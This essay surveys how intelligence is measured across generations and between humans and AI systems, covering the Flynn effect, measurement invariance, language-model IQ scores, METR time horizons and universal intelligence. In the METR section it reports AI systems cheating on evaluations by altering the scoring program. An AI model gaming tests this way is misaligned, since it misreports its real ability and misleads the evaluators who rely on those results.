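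Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* cites the psychologist Ulric Neisser's estimate that the average American IQ in 1932 was 80 by later standards. By the same standards, nearly a quarter of Americans would have counted as "deficient". Yet Americans at the time ran farms and railways, and Flynn asked whether we are really to believe that a large part of the population couldn't understand the rules of baseball.

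The average score of Dutch recruits on a test of abstract patterns rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. When the average rises from 100 to 120, scores above 150 by the old standard become more than fifty times as common. If intelligence had risen as much as the scores, the Netherlands should have had many more geniuses, but Flynn found no sign that anyone had noticed them. He concluded in 1987 that IQ tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

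Other researchers have looked for signs of rising intelligence outside IQ tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that top chess players have become younger, scientists publish more articles, and inventors file more patents. This is weak evidence, because chess players now have better training and many more people work in research.

The rise also matters for people near the cutoff for intellectual disability. If scores rise by 0.28 points a year, someone who scores 74 on a test with standards set twenty years ago would score about 68 by current standards. In the United States, that difference could affect whether a child qualifies for special education or whether a court may sentence a murderer to death.

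### When two generations' scores are comparable

A test can rank people correctly within each generation and still give a misleading comparison between generations. In the Similarities section, for example, people answer questions like "What do dogs and rabbits have in common?" The expected answer is that both are mammals. Flynn suggested that someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and useful to know but doesn't earn full marks.

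Suppose people born in 1890 give the expected answer to a question three times in ten, while people born in 1980 with the same reasoning ability give it nine times in ten. The question is then easier for the later generation for reasons other than ability. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score regardless of their group.

If every question favours the later generation by the same amount, the test still ranks people born in 1890 correctly against each other, because it handicaps them all equally. It would also still predict which of them will do well at school. Good predictions within a generation therefore don't show that its scores can be compared with another generation's.

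Researchers can test for invariance by comparing several parts of a test. In the simple model behind the g factor, a person's expected score on part *i* is

*bᵢ + aᵢ·g*

where *aᵢ* is again how strongly that part depends on *g*, and *bᵢ* is the expected score of someone whose *g* is zero. Invariance requires *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* to be the same for both generations. If they are, and average *g* rises by some amount, the gain on each part is *aᵢ* times that amount. Vocabulary and Similarities depend on *g* to about the same degree, so a rise in *g* alone should have raised both by about the same number of points. The actual gains of roughly 4 and 24 points are impossible to reconcile with this, unless *bᵢ* changed for at least one of them.

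Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, carried out a more general version of this check. Their models allowed for several underlying abilities, so scores could rise unevenly without breaking invariance, as long as the parts that depended on the same ability rose together in the right proportions. They applied it to five sets of results:

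- Dutch adults who took the Wechsler test, a standard IQ test, between 1967 and 1999
- Dutch results on a set of aptitude tests from 1984 and 1995
- Dutch children's results on an intelligence test from 1982 and 1993
- Estonian results that other researchers had already published
- Danish results that other researchers had already published

Wicherts and colleagues found that invariance failed. On some, but not all, parts of the tests, people from one generation scored higher than equally able people from the other, by the same amount at every level of ability. Some abilities may have risen, but a rise in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure can't fully explain the gains, so we can't tell from the difference between two generations' total scores how much more able the later one is.

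Changes in how questions function can also make a gain look smaller. RiotIQ's *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* summarises a study of questions that appeared in all three French Wechsler tests of 1989, 1999 and 2009. More than half changed in difficulty or another statistical property. Verbal questions tended to get harder, while two kinds of visual puzzle got easier. Most of the changes were small, but together they hid a rise in ability.

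A commenter on the same page doubts that researchers should always correct for such changes, arguing that people who find vocabulary questions harder because they know fewer words really have lost some crystallised intelligence. The objection is reasonable when people's knowledge has shrunk, but not when a word has gone out of use and they have learned others instead. Statistics can show that a question has become harder for people of the same overall ability, but someone still has to decide whether the cause is part of what the test should measure.

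### What might have improved

People's general ability may have risen. Children ate better and had fewer infections, and a healthier brain might be better at everything. Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains slowed sharply during the Second World War, which fits this explanation, although they didn't test the effect of nutrition directly. Researchers have also reported gains in infants, which schooling can hardly explain.

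If a rise in general ability explains the gains, they should be largest on the tests that depend most on *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek found the reverse, but their result depends on how they classified the tests. They treated knowledge tests as the most dependent on *g* and abstract reasoning tests as the least, although many psychologists regard abstract reasoning as one of the best single measures of *g*.

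*To g or Not to g?* avoids this problem by looking at separate parts of the Wechsler test for children, using results collected from 1,187 American children between 1957 and 1999. The gains didn't closely follow each part's dependence on *g*. Scores on puzzles with pictures and blocks rose more than expected, and scores on verbal parts rose less. But the pattern depended on what the researchers compared. Puzzle scores rose more than verbal scores when they compared versions of the test, and slightly less when they compared children born at different times.

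In Austria, scores rose while the *g* factor seems to have weakened. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared samples from 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that people who did well on one test had become less likely to do well on the others. The paper suggests that people are specialising more. The last sample was less than half the size of the first and much better educated, which may account for part of the change. Still, a population can do better on every test while *g* explains less of how its members differ.

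Flynn used the decathlon to explain why IQ scores needn't rise in line with *g*. Athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so a statistician could extract a general athletic factor. If a country became obsessed with sprinting, its sprint times could improve while its javelin throws and general athletic ability stayed the same. The improvement in sprinting would still be real, and gains in IQ scores can likewise have value without a clear link to *g*.

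The gains could be improvements in particular skills. If so, we would expect some scores to rise while others stall or fall, and this has happened. Pietschnig and Voracek report that from the mid-1980s, fluid scores kept rising by about 2 points a decade, but crystallised scores almost stopped rising. However, nearly any pattern would fit this explanation unless we also specify which skills should improve.

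Flynn thought IQ scores rose because modern schooling and work had given people new **habits of abstract thought**, such as sorting things into categories and reasoning about imaginary cases. He often cited interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Central Asian peasants in the 1930s. Luria told them that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether there were camels in that city. Some said they couldn't know because they had never been there. They could reason well about things they dealt with, but saw no point in drawing conclusions from a stranger's made-up premises.

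This explains the huge gain on Similarities, and why average people in 1900 could score so badly on today's tests without being intellectually disabled. It also fits Pietschnig and Voracek's finding that adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, since adults have had longer to acquire the habits. But it doesn't explain gains in infants. It also seems to predict larger gains in fluid scores where economies modernised faster, but Pietschnig and Voracek found almost no link between those scores and economic growth. Flynn's habits probably explain much of the gain in older children and adults, but something else must have raised infants' scores.

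Scores rose fastest in the 1920s and early 1930s, before television, computers or video games were common enough to give many people practice with visual puzzles. Pietschnig and Voracek also cite a gain of about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 in rural Kenya, where few people had such devices. In an experiment they cite, expert video game players did no better than others on an abstract reasoning test.

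The gains might also reflect **familiarity with tests**. People who have taken many multiple-choice tests learn to guess when they don't know an answer. On a test with eight options per question, someone who guesses on 16 questions instead of leaving them blank can expect 2 more correct answers. If this were the main cause, gains should be largest on multiple-choice tests, begin when such tests became common, and stop once everybody guesses. The largest gains were on abstract reasoning tests, which are often multiple-choice, and gains have slowed in recent decades. But scores were already rising before schools and armies used these tests widely, and they also rose on knowledge tests that leave little room for guessing. Two studies that corrected for guessing found that it explained part of the gains, but that substantial gains remained.

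Whether people became more intelligent therefore depends on what we mean by intelligence. If it is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, people who can reason about unfamiliar and imaginary cases have gained some of that ability, particularly for life in a modern society. The scores are much weaker evidence of a gain if intelligence is how easily somebody learns. A peasant who had never sorted animals into mammals and reptiles might have learned to do so in an afternoon, and nobody tested how easily people in 1900 could learn such things.

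### When scores began to fall

In several countries, IQ scores have stopped rising or started to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and a later analysis that found them in thirteen countries on four continents. The best evidence about the cause comes from Norway, where nearly all young men used to take the same test before military service. Their average scores rose for decades, then began to fall among men born after 1975.

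Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers born between 1962 and 1991 and found the rise, the turning point and the decline in scores all within families. Some researchers had suggested that such declines are genetic, because less intelligent people were having more children. That would lower average scores by changing the mix of families, but it couldn't make younger brothers score lower than older brothers with the same parents.

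This rules out both genes and immigration as the main cause. Bratsberg and Rogeberg say in a plain summary of the work, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), that any genetic effect was negligible and that they don't know which environmental changes were responsible. Those changes must have affected brothers differently depending on when they were born, as changes in schools or in how teenagers spend their time would.

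However, comparing brothers can't show whether ability fell or the test became less suitable, because the test is also more dated for the younger brother, given his schooling and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that scores in Norway fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. One study it reviews attributes this to digital tools that do people's sums for them and to outdated vocabulary questions. Another, which checked measurement invariance, suggests that changes in the test's properties and growing specialisation may explain the scores better than a change in general intelligence.

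If Norwegians have stopped practising mental arithmetic, they have lost a skill. But the earlier rise in IQ scores was poor evidence that their grandparents were intellectually disabled, and the fall in scores is no better evidence that Norwegians have become less intelligent.

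## Can machines be placed on a scale built from human performance?

IQ scores can mislead when we compare people from different generations, so we should expect more problems when we compare people with computer programs. People still rate machines by human performance because everyone has some idea of what a person can do. Researchers have tried giving machines IQ tests, grading questions by how many of the world's people could answer them, and measuring tasks by how many hours they take people.

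### A short program with an average IQ

In 2003 a student and a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia wrote a program that took IQ tests. The program, described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), had about 960 lines of code, which was tiny even then. It uses keywords to identify the type of question, then tries a few rules. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it checks whether each number is the previous one plus a constant or times a constant, and answers 48. In puzzles like "wi..nt", the same two letters must end one word and begin another. The program searches a word list until it finds letters that fit, such as *re*, which makes *wire* and *rent*.

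On twelve tests the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by retyping most of the questions into a form it could read. When it couldn't take a question at all, for instance because it involved pictures, they gave it the average mark for guessing. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and were lowest on tests that relied more on language and general knowledge. It still scored above 100 on eight of the twelve, yet nobody would say that it was as intelligent as an average person. It couldn't attempt a type of puzzle that its programmers hadn't thought of.

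Eight years later, just after IBM's computer Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to do what this program had already partly done. He offered to have experts put together a new set of intelligence tests for Watson and give it a real IQ. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that experts could no doubt find questions that an average person can answer and the earlier program can't. Programmers would then improve the program, and the experts would have to look for new questions. Like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, such a test would tell people apart from the machines of the day without measuring the intelligence of either.

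They also pointed out that an IQ is a rank within a population, and that machines don't form one. Someone can write a program that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong, so the idea of an average machine makes no sense. We can still rank a machine among people, as Sanghi and Dowe did. But we care about a person's rank mostly because people who do well on IQ tests tend to be good at other things, and this may not be true of machines.

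Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that we can't assume the correlations found in people hold for machines. In people, for example, completing a series of numbers depends heavily on *g*, but a few hundred lines of code can do it. Reading distorted letters takes people so little thought that it probably hardly depends on *g* at all, yet most computers couldn't do it at the time.

### Language models take the test

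Language models can attempt questthat nobody programmed them to answer, so a high score from one might be better evidence. Maxim Lott, who runs the website Tracking AI, regularly gives them a public test of 35 visual puzzles from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, Lott may ask up to ten times.

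Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Its successor, o3, had an IQ score of 136, and by April 2026 Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro shared first place at 145.

Testing a model on puzzles from a public website is risky because the puzzles and their answers may be in its training data. The model could then recall an answer without working it out. The blogger Cremieux compares this to showing one group of people the answer key. That group's scores would depend on memory while everyone else's depended on reasoning, so the test would lack measurement invariance across the two groups.

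Something similar happens when people take the same exam twice. Cremieux cites a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of a medical admissions exam. Students' first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades over three years. When they retook the exam, their scores correlated less with intelligence and much more with memory, and no longer predicted grades.

To deal with this, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, while the older GPT-4o scored 95 and 64. A model that had seen the public test would show this kind of gap, but the two sets of questions may not be equally hard, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 20- or 31-point difference came from memory.

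Scores on the offline test have risen too. In July 2026 two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it, the first models to pass 130, and Claude Fable 5 scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Memorised answers can't easily explain a rise from 64 to 136 on unpublished questions. Practice might explain some of it, since these puzzles combine a few rules, and a model trained on thousands of them may recognise the rules in a new one. Still, only about one person in 120 scores 136 or more, so it is fair to say that these models now solve such puzzles better than nearly everyone.

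It is much harder to say what else follows from these scores, because they depend so much on how the questions are presented. In the April table in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 145 when it gets the puzzles as pictures and 73 when it gets them in words. A person with the first score would be in the top 0.2 percent of the population, and one with the second would be in the bottom 4 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus scores higher with words, getting 130, compared with 82 for pictures. Neither model has a single IQ that we could use to predict how it will do at something else.

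A broader test gives equally uneven results. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which 18 older models, including GPT-4, took a set of IQ tests with 14 kinds of question. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. None could count the shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none got more than 20 percent of the missing-number questions right. The 960-line program of 2003 was best at number puzzles like these. Newer models would probably do much better, but the comparison shows that a machine's performance on one part of an IQ test can tell us very little about how it will do on another.

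### Do people and machines find the same questions hard?

Two test-takers can get the same total score in different ways, but if they solve puzzles similarly, they should tend to fail the same ones. Cremieux checked this in 2024 with 26 puzzles that psychologists had already given to people. He wrote them out in words, gave them to the model Claude 3 Opus fifty times, and planned to test measurement invariance.

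That plan failed because Claude gave nearly the same answers every time. The statistical model only works if test-takers differ, and fifty runs of one program are more like one person taking the test fifty times than fifty people taking it once. So Cremieux compared the difficulty of the questions instead. Human groups with different amounts of training on such puzzles found the same ones hard, but which ones Claude got right or wrong was essentially unrelated to how hard they were for humans.

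Claude's results may have differed from people's because Claude read descriptions while the people looked at pictures. To test this, Cremieux gave the typed descriptions to 36 volunteers. Their results matched those of the people who had seen the pictures and correlated at −0.08 with Claude's, so the use of descriptions alone doesn't explain the difference.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from a small exercise on one model, now old, by a blogger who gave himself an hour to write it up. The method also can't check a model that solves nearly every question, because such a model has too few failures to compare with people's. Cremieux says the result doesn't prove that machine and human intelligence are incomparable. However, it means that anyone who interprets a model's score as they would a person's has to show that the questions work the same way for both.

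### Levels set by the world's population

Human performance might still provide a unit for measuring machines, even if they don't think like people. James Watt measured the power of steam engines against that of horses, even though the two work differently. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* to argue for measuring AI in units based on the whole of humanity.

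They don't try to measure intelligence as a single thing. Instead they use 18 separate scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and natural science. An AI model reads each test question and follows a published set of rules to rate how much it demands of each ability, from 0 to 5 or more. Each level is supposed to correspond to the share of the world's people who would answer correctly:

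*L = −log_B(p)*

Here *p* is that share and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A machine that can answer level 3 questions could do what one person in a thousand can do.

The population includes everyone, even babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier to reach than if they had used only healthy, educated adults. But they argue that the choice of population only sets the scale, as the choice of water did for Celsius, and that one can place educated adults on it afterwards.

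Nobody has given a test to a fair sample of everyone alive, so they had to estimate *p*. They started with results from five sources: two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a set of free reasoning tests (ICAR), a reasoning test that 168,000 middle-aged British people took, and a set of questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States. Then they asked language models to adjust these results to represent the whole world. For example, one PISA question gives a formula that links a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast he is walking. Of the 15-year-olds who took it, 19 percent got it right. The language model estimates what share of people worldwide would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, health and how much people forget.

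Romero and colleagues tested whether language models can make such adjustments by giving them the results of part of a sample, such as the women or the people from one country, and asking them to estimate the results of the whole sample. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that the whole sample did as well as the part.

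The method worked badly on TIMSS. The language model's estimates correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted figures, so using the model made the ranking of the questions worse. The estimates did best for English-speaking and Western countries. For a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was close to zero. This is a serious weakness in a scale for the world's population, most of which lives outside the countries where the method works.

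The most useful result is that levels on different scales don't match. Romero and colleagues first assumed that each level is ten times rarer than the last. They then estimated the actual base for each ability, and the last column shows what that base implies for a rise of two levels.

| Ability | Estimated base | How much rarer success is two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a person) | 32 | About 1,000 times |
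| Attention | 17 | About 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 3 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 2.6 times |

By human standards, a machine at level 4 on every scale would therefore be far more exceptional at long tasks than at comprehension. But some of these bases are rough. A base near 1 may mean that the rules for rating questions don't capture what people find hard. On questions about other people's thoughts and feelings, people even succeeded more often as the rated difficulty rose. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples.

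They describe the levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, and the scale does have a natural zero, the point where everybody succeeds. But it isn't obvious that level 4, which one person in ten thousand reaches, represents twice the ability of level 2, which one in a hundred reaches. Like IQ, the scale measures how rare a performance is. If schools taught more people to do something, a machine's level at it would drop even though the machine hadn't changed. The scale also has an upper limit. With a base of 10, something that only one living person can do is at level 9.9, and something that nobody can do has no level.

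This approach requires that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to doubt, and that some would call a common scale "wishful thinking". They reply that people's and machines' errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. For instance, both people and language models fail more often as sums or anagrams get measurably harder. Difficulty can therefore be shared on average, even if it isn't for some types of question, such as the hidden shapes. Romero and colleagues also mention that AI systems do worse on tasks that take people longer, which is the basis of the best-known attempt to measure machines in human units.

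### Hours of human work

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, which ranged from choosing the right file to training a small model. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. AI systems then tried each task several times.

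For each system, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the system's chance of success is

*P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

*h* is the system's *time horizon*. When a task takes a person this long, *t* equals *h* and the system's chance of success is one half. *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Both *t* and *h* measure human time, so a system with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

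If *β* is 1, this is the same formula as Rasch's model of ability and difficulty, *a / (a + d)*, with the horizon as the ability and human time as the difficulty. METR makes an important improvement by measuring difficulty directly, as the time a task takes people, instead of inferring it from who gets a question right.

These are METR's estimates for some well-known models. The first four come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

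| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months. METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to measure how far Claude Mythos Preview's horizon exceeds that length, though it can in principle add more.

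### What the hours depend on

Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one system's horizon is twice another's. It means the first system succeeds half the time on tasks twice as long as those that the second completes half the time. None of the IQ scores allows this kind of comparison. But the number of hours depends on several choices.

A system's time horizon depends partly on the success rate required. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent, but only about 3 hours at 80 percent. If we take these as exactly 16 and 3 and follow the same curve, its horizon is 27 minutes at 95 percent and less than 4 minutes at 99 percent. The last two figures are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken literally, but they show why a system with a 16-hour horizon isn't a replacement for someone who can be trusted with two days of work.

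A model's horizon also depends on the tasks. METR's mostly involve writing code, and a computer can usually check the result. In 2025 METR found that models' horizons were dozens of times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for programming. Romero and colleagues object that human working time doesn't yet provide a single scale for all kinds of thinking, and that METR's sample of people is very specific.

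A system's horizon depends a lot on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix the same problems. The maintainers weren't necessarily cleverer, since they already knew the code. The same task can therefore take one skilled person an hour and another most of a working day.

The largest uncertainty in the latest figures comes from cheating. An AI system may pass the automatic check without doing the task, for instance by altering the scoring program. Suppose a system completes the task in four of ten attempts, fails in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if we leave those attempts out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270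 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for estimating how much useful work a system will do, but a system that finds a flaw in the scoring program has also shown some ability.

Even a perfectly reliable time-horizon figure wouldn't measure how intelligent a system is. A task can take a person eight hours because it needs a difficult idea or because it involves checking four hundred invoices. Suppose that, for each minute's worth of human work, a system has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. It will complete a task that takes a person 69 minutes half the time. If its developers cut the chance to half a percent, its horizon doubles to 138 minutes. The system now makes fewer such mistakes, which is very valuable, but it might not understand anything new. Calling it twice as intelligent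 would require a theory that connects task length with intelligence, and METR doesn't offer one.

### Fair conditions for people and machines

Whichever scale we use, we also have to decide what counts as a fair test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) takes up an old distinction from the study of language and the mind. *Competence* is what someone knows or is able to do, and *performance* is what they do on a given occasion. A person who knows the rules of grammar will still make mistakes when tired. Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines often see a difference in performance and assume a difference in competence.

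His examples come from image-recognition programs. Researchers have made pictures that look like television static to people but that a program labels with high confidence as a robin or an armadillo. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "static". When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label the program had chosen, they guessed right much more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from giving people an answer that the program didn't have.

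GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 on puzzles described in words may be a case of this. The model scored 145 when the same puzzles were shown as pictures, so it can evidently find the patterns, and something about the written version lowered its score. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

The same caution applies when a machine outscores people. A model trained on the answers can do well without the competence the test is meant to detect. People can also be handicapped. The programmers METR hired were seeing the code for the first time, and a person who takes an IQ test hasn't practised on every similar puzzle on the web.

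Removing such differences isn't always right, however. A company that wants its software fixed has no reason to care whether having read millions of programs gives a model an unfair advantage, because the model will still have that advantage at work. But a psychologist who wants to know whether the model learns as easily as a person would have to give both something new to learn and count how many examples each needs.

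## Can a definition that mentions no species supply a common scale?

We could start from a definition of intelligence that applies to anything able to act, and derive a scale from that, instead of measuring machines against people. In 2007 Legg and Hutter tried this by turning their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula for what they call *universal intelligence*.

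### Universal intelligence

The formula involves an *agent* and an *environment*. The agent could be a person, a rat or a program. It acts, and the environment returns something to observe and a reward, which is a number. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins after each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they're biased, a good player will notice and adapt.

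A tester can use rewards to set a task for a rat or a program that doesn't understand instructions, as animal trainers do with food. Nearly any game, puzzle or job can be set this way. But an agent that could have done the task may still do badly because it never worked out what the task was.

To find an agent's universal intelligence, one would put it in every environment that a computer could simulate and work out the total reward it can expect in each. This total can never exceed 1. One would then multiply each total by a weight and add up the results:

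*Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)*

*π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment and *V(μ, π)* is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, so *K* is small for that string. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a trillion coin tosses.

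Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine can't do anything else. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above both, and higher still if it remembers more of its past moves or plans further ahead. AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged across those environments by weight.

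Legg and Hutter's definition gives humans and machines a common scale, but nobody can say where humans fall on it. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score very high compared with some machine-learning programs.

### Why some environments have to count more

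Legg and Hutter can't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. Equal weights would be useless even with a finite number, because any two methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem (a result known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*). Suppose an environment has shown 0, 0, 0 and the agent must guess what comes next. The next symbol is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another. If both worlds count equally, an agent that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one that expects it to break.

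Some critics have argued from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. It gives simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58.

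They think that following this principle can be a better sign of intelligence than success. In their example, a man offers you twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time. He gives you each note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. You don't know that he'll shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A clever player will have learned by then to say yes and will die, while a dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live.

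*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is a good working rule, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more when we compare minds. An environment whose description is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. A single environment as complex as a kitchen or a courtroom therefore counts for almost nothing, although complex environments may still matter together because there are so many of them.

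The weights can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B | More intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 | 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325 | A |
| 1/4 and 1/2 | 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.275 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 | B |

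The weights in the first row apply if the shortest programs for the two environments are one bit and two bits long, and the weights in the second row apply if those lengths are swapped. Each agent behaves the same way in both rows.

No program can calculate these lengths for every string. Suppose one could work out *K* for any string. We could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. If this second program were only a million bits long, it would be a million-bit description of a string that has no description that short, which is a contradiction.

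Legg and Hutter don't consider this fatal. No test can prove that a sequence of numbers is random either, but mathematicians still have a good definition of randomness and use tests that catch most failures. They suggest testing the agent in randomly generated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also accounts for a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test. They warn that this isn't straightforward because the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that more computing can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

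An older test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, already uses a measure of complexity that can be calculated. Test-takers give the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and harder ones such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where it is g. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with people, but object that test-takers only have to spot patterns and never have to act. A machine could also do well with a short program written for letter series, as the 960-line program of 2003 did on IQ tests.

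### Who chooses the language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a one-word command for the rules of chess, chess counts as a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

Any such machine can run another's programs using a translator, so changing machines can lengthen a description by at most the translator's length. Even so, a change of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking of agents A and B. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people stuck to simple reference machines.

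Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Some allowable choices of weights give 99.9 percent of the total to a single environment, in which the first move brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it happens to make the right first move and below 0.001 if it doesn't, however well or badly it does in every other environment.

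Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, the best possible agent under one machine's weights, can have an intelligence score close to zero under another's. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives a score as close as we like to the maximum.

One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another when every environment a computer can simulate is included. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. Any ranking of agents on this scale therefore comes from the weights given to the environments.

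Researchers have looked for a reference machine that isn't arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to derive one from the machines themselves by giving more weight to those that others can simulate with short translators, but he found that the weights never converge. One could also require short translators in both directions between the reference machine and some ordinary one, but somebody would then have to choose the ordinary one.

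This requirement might not even exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI follow a fixed plan as long as the plan's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is one thousandth, running an ordinary machine's programs on Leike and Hutter's machine takes only ten extra bits. Translating in the other direction also takes a fairly short program if the plan is simple, such as always pressing the same button.

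No sensible researcher would choose such a machine, and the proofs don't show that sensible choices lead to different rankings in easy cases. Any sensible choice would probably give a higher score to an agent that learns than to one that acts at random. But people and AI systems are each better at different things, as agents A and B are, so even a modest change in the weights might reverse their order.

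Leike and Hutter mention that the scale's weights can be chosen symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores one half. Since every score is below 1, nothing could then be twice as intelligent as that agent, and a prediction that intelligence will grow a billionfold would make no sense on this scale.

### Chollet's alternative

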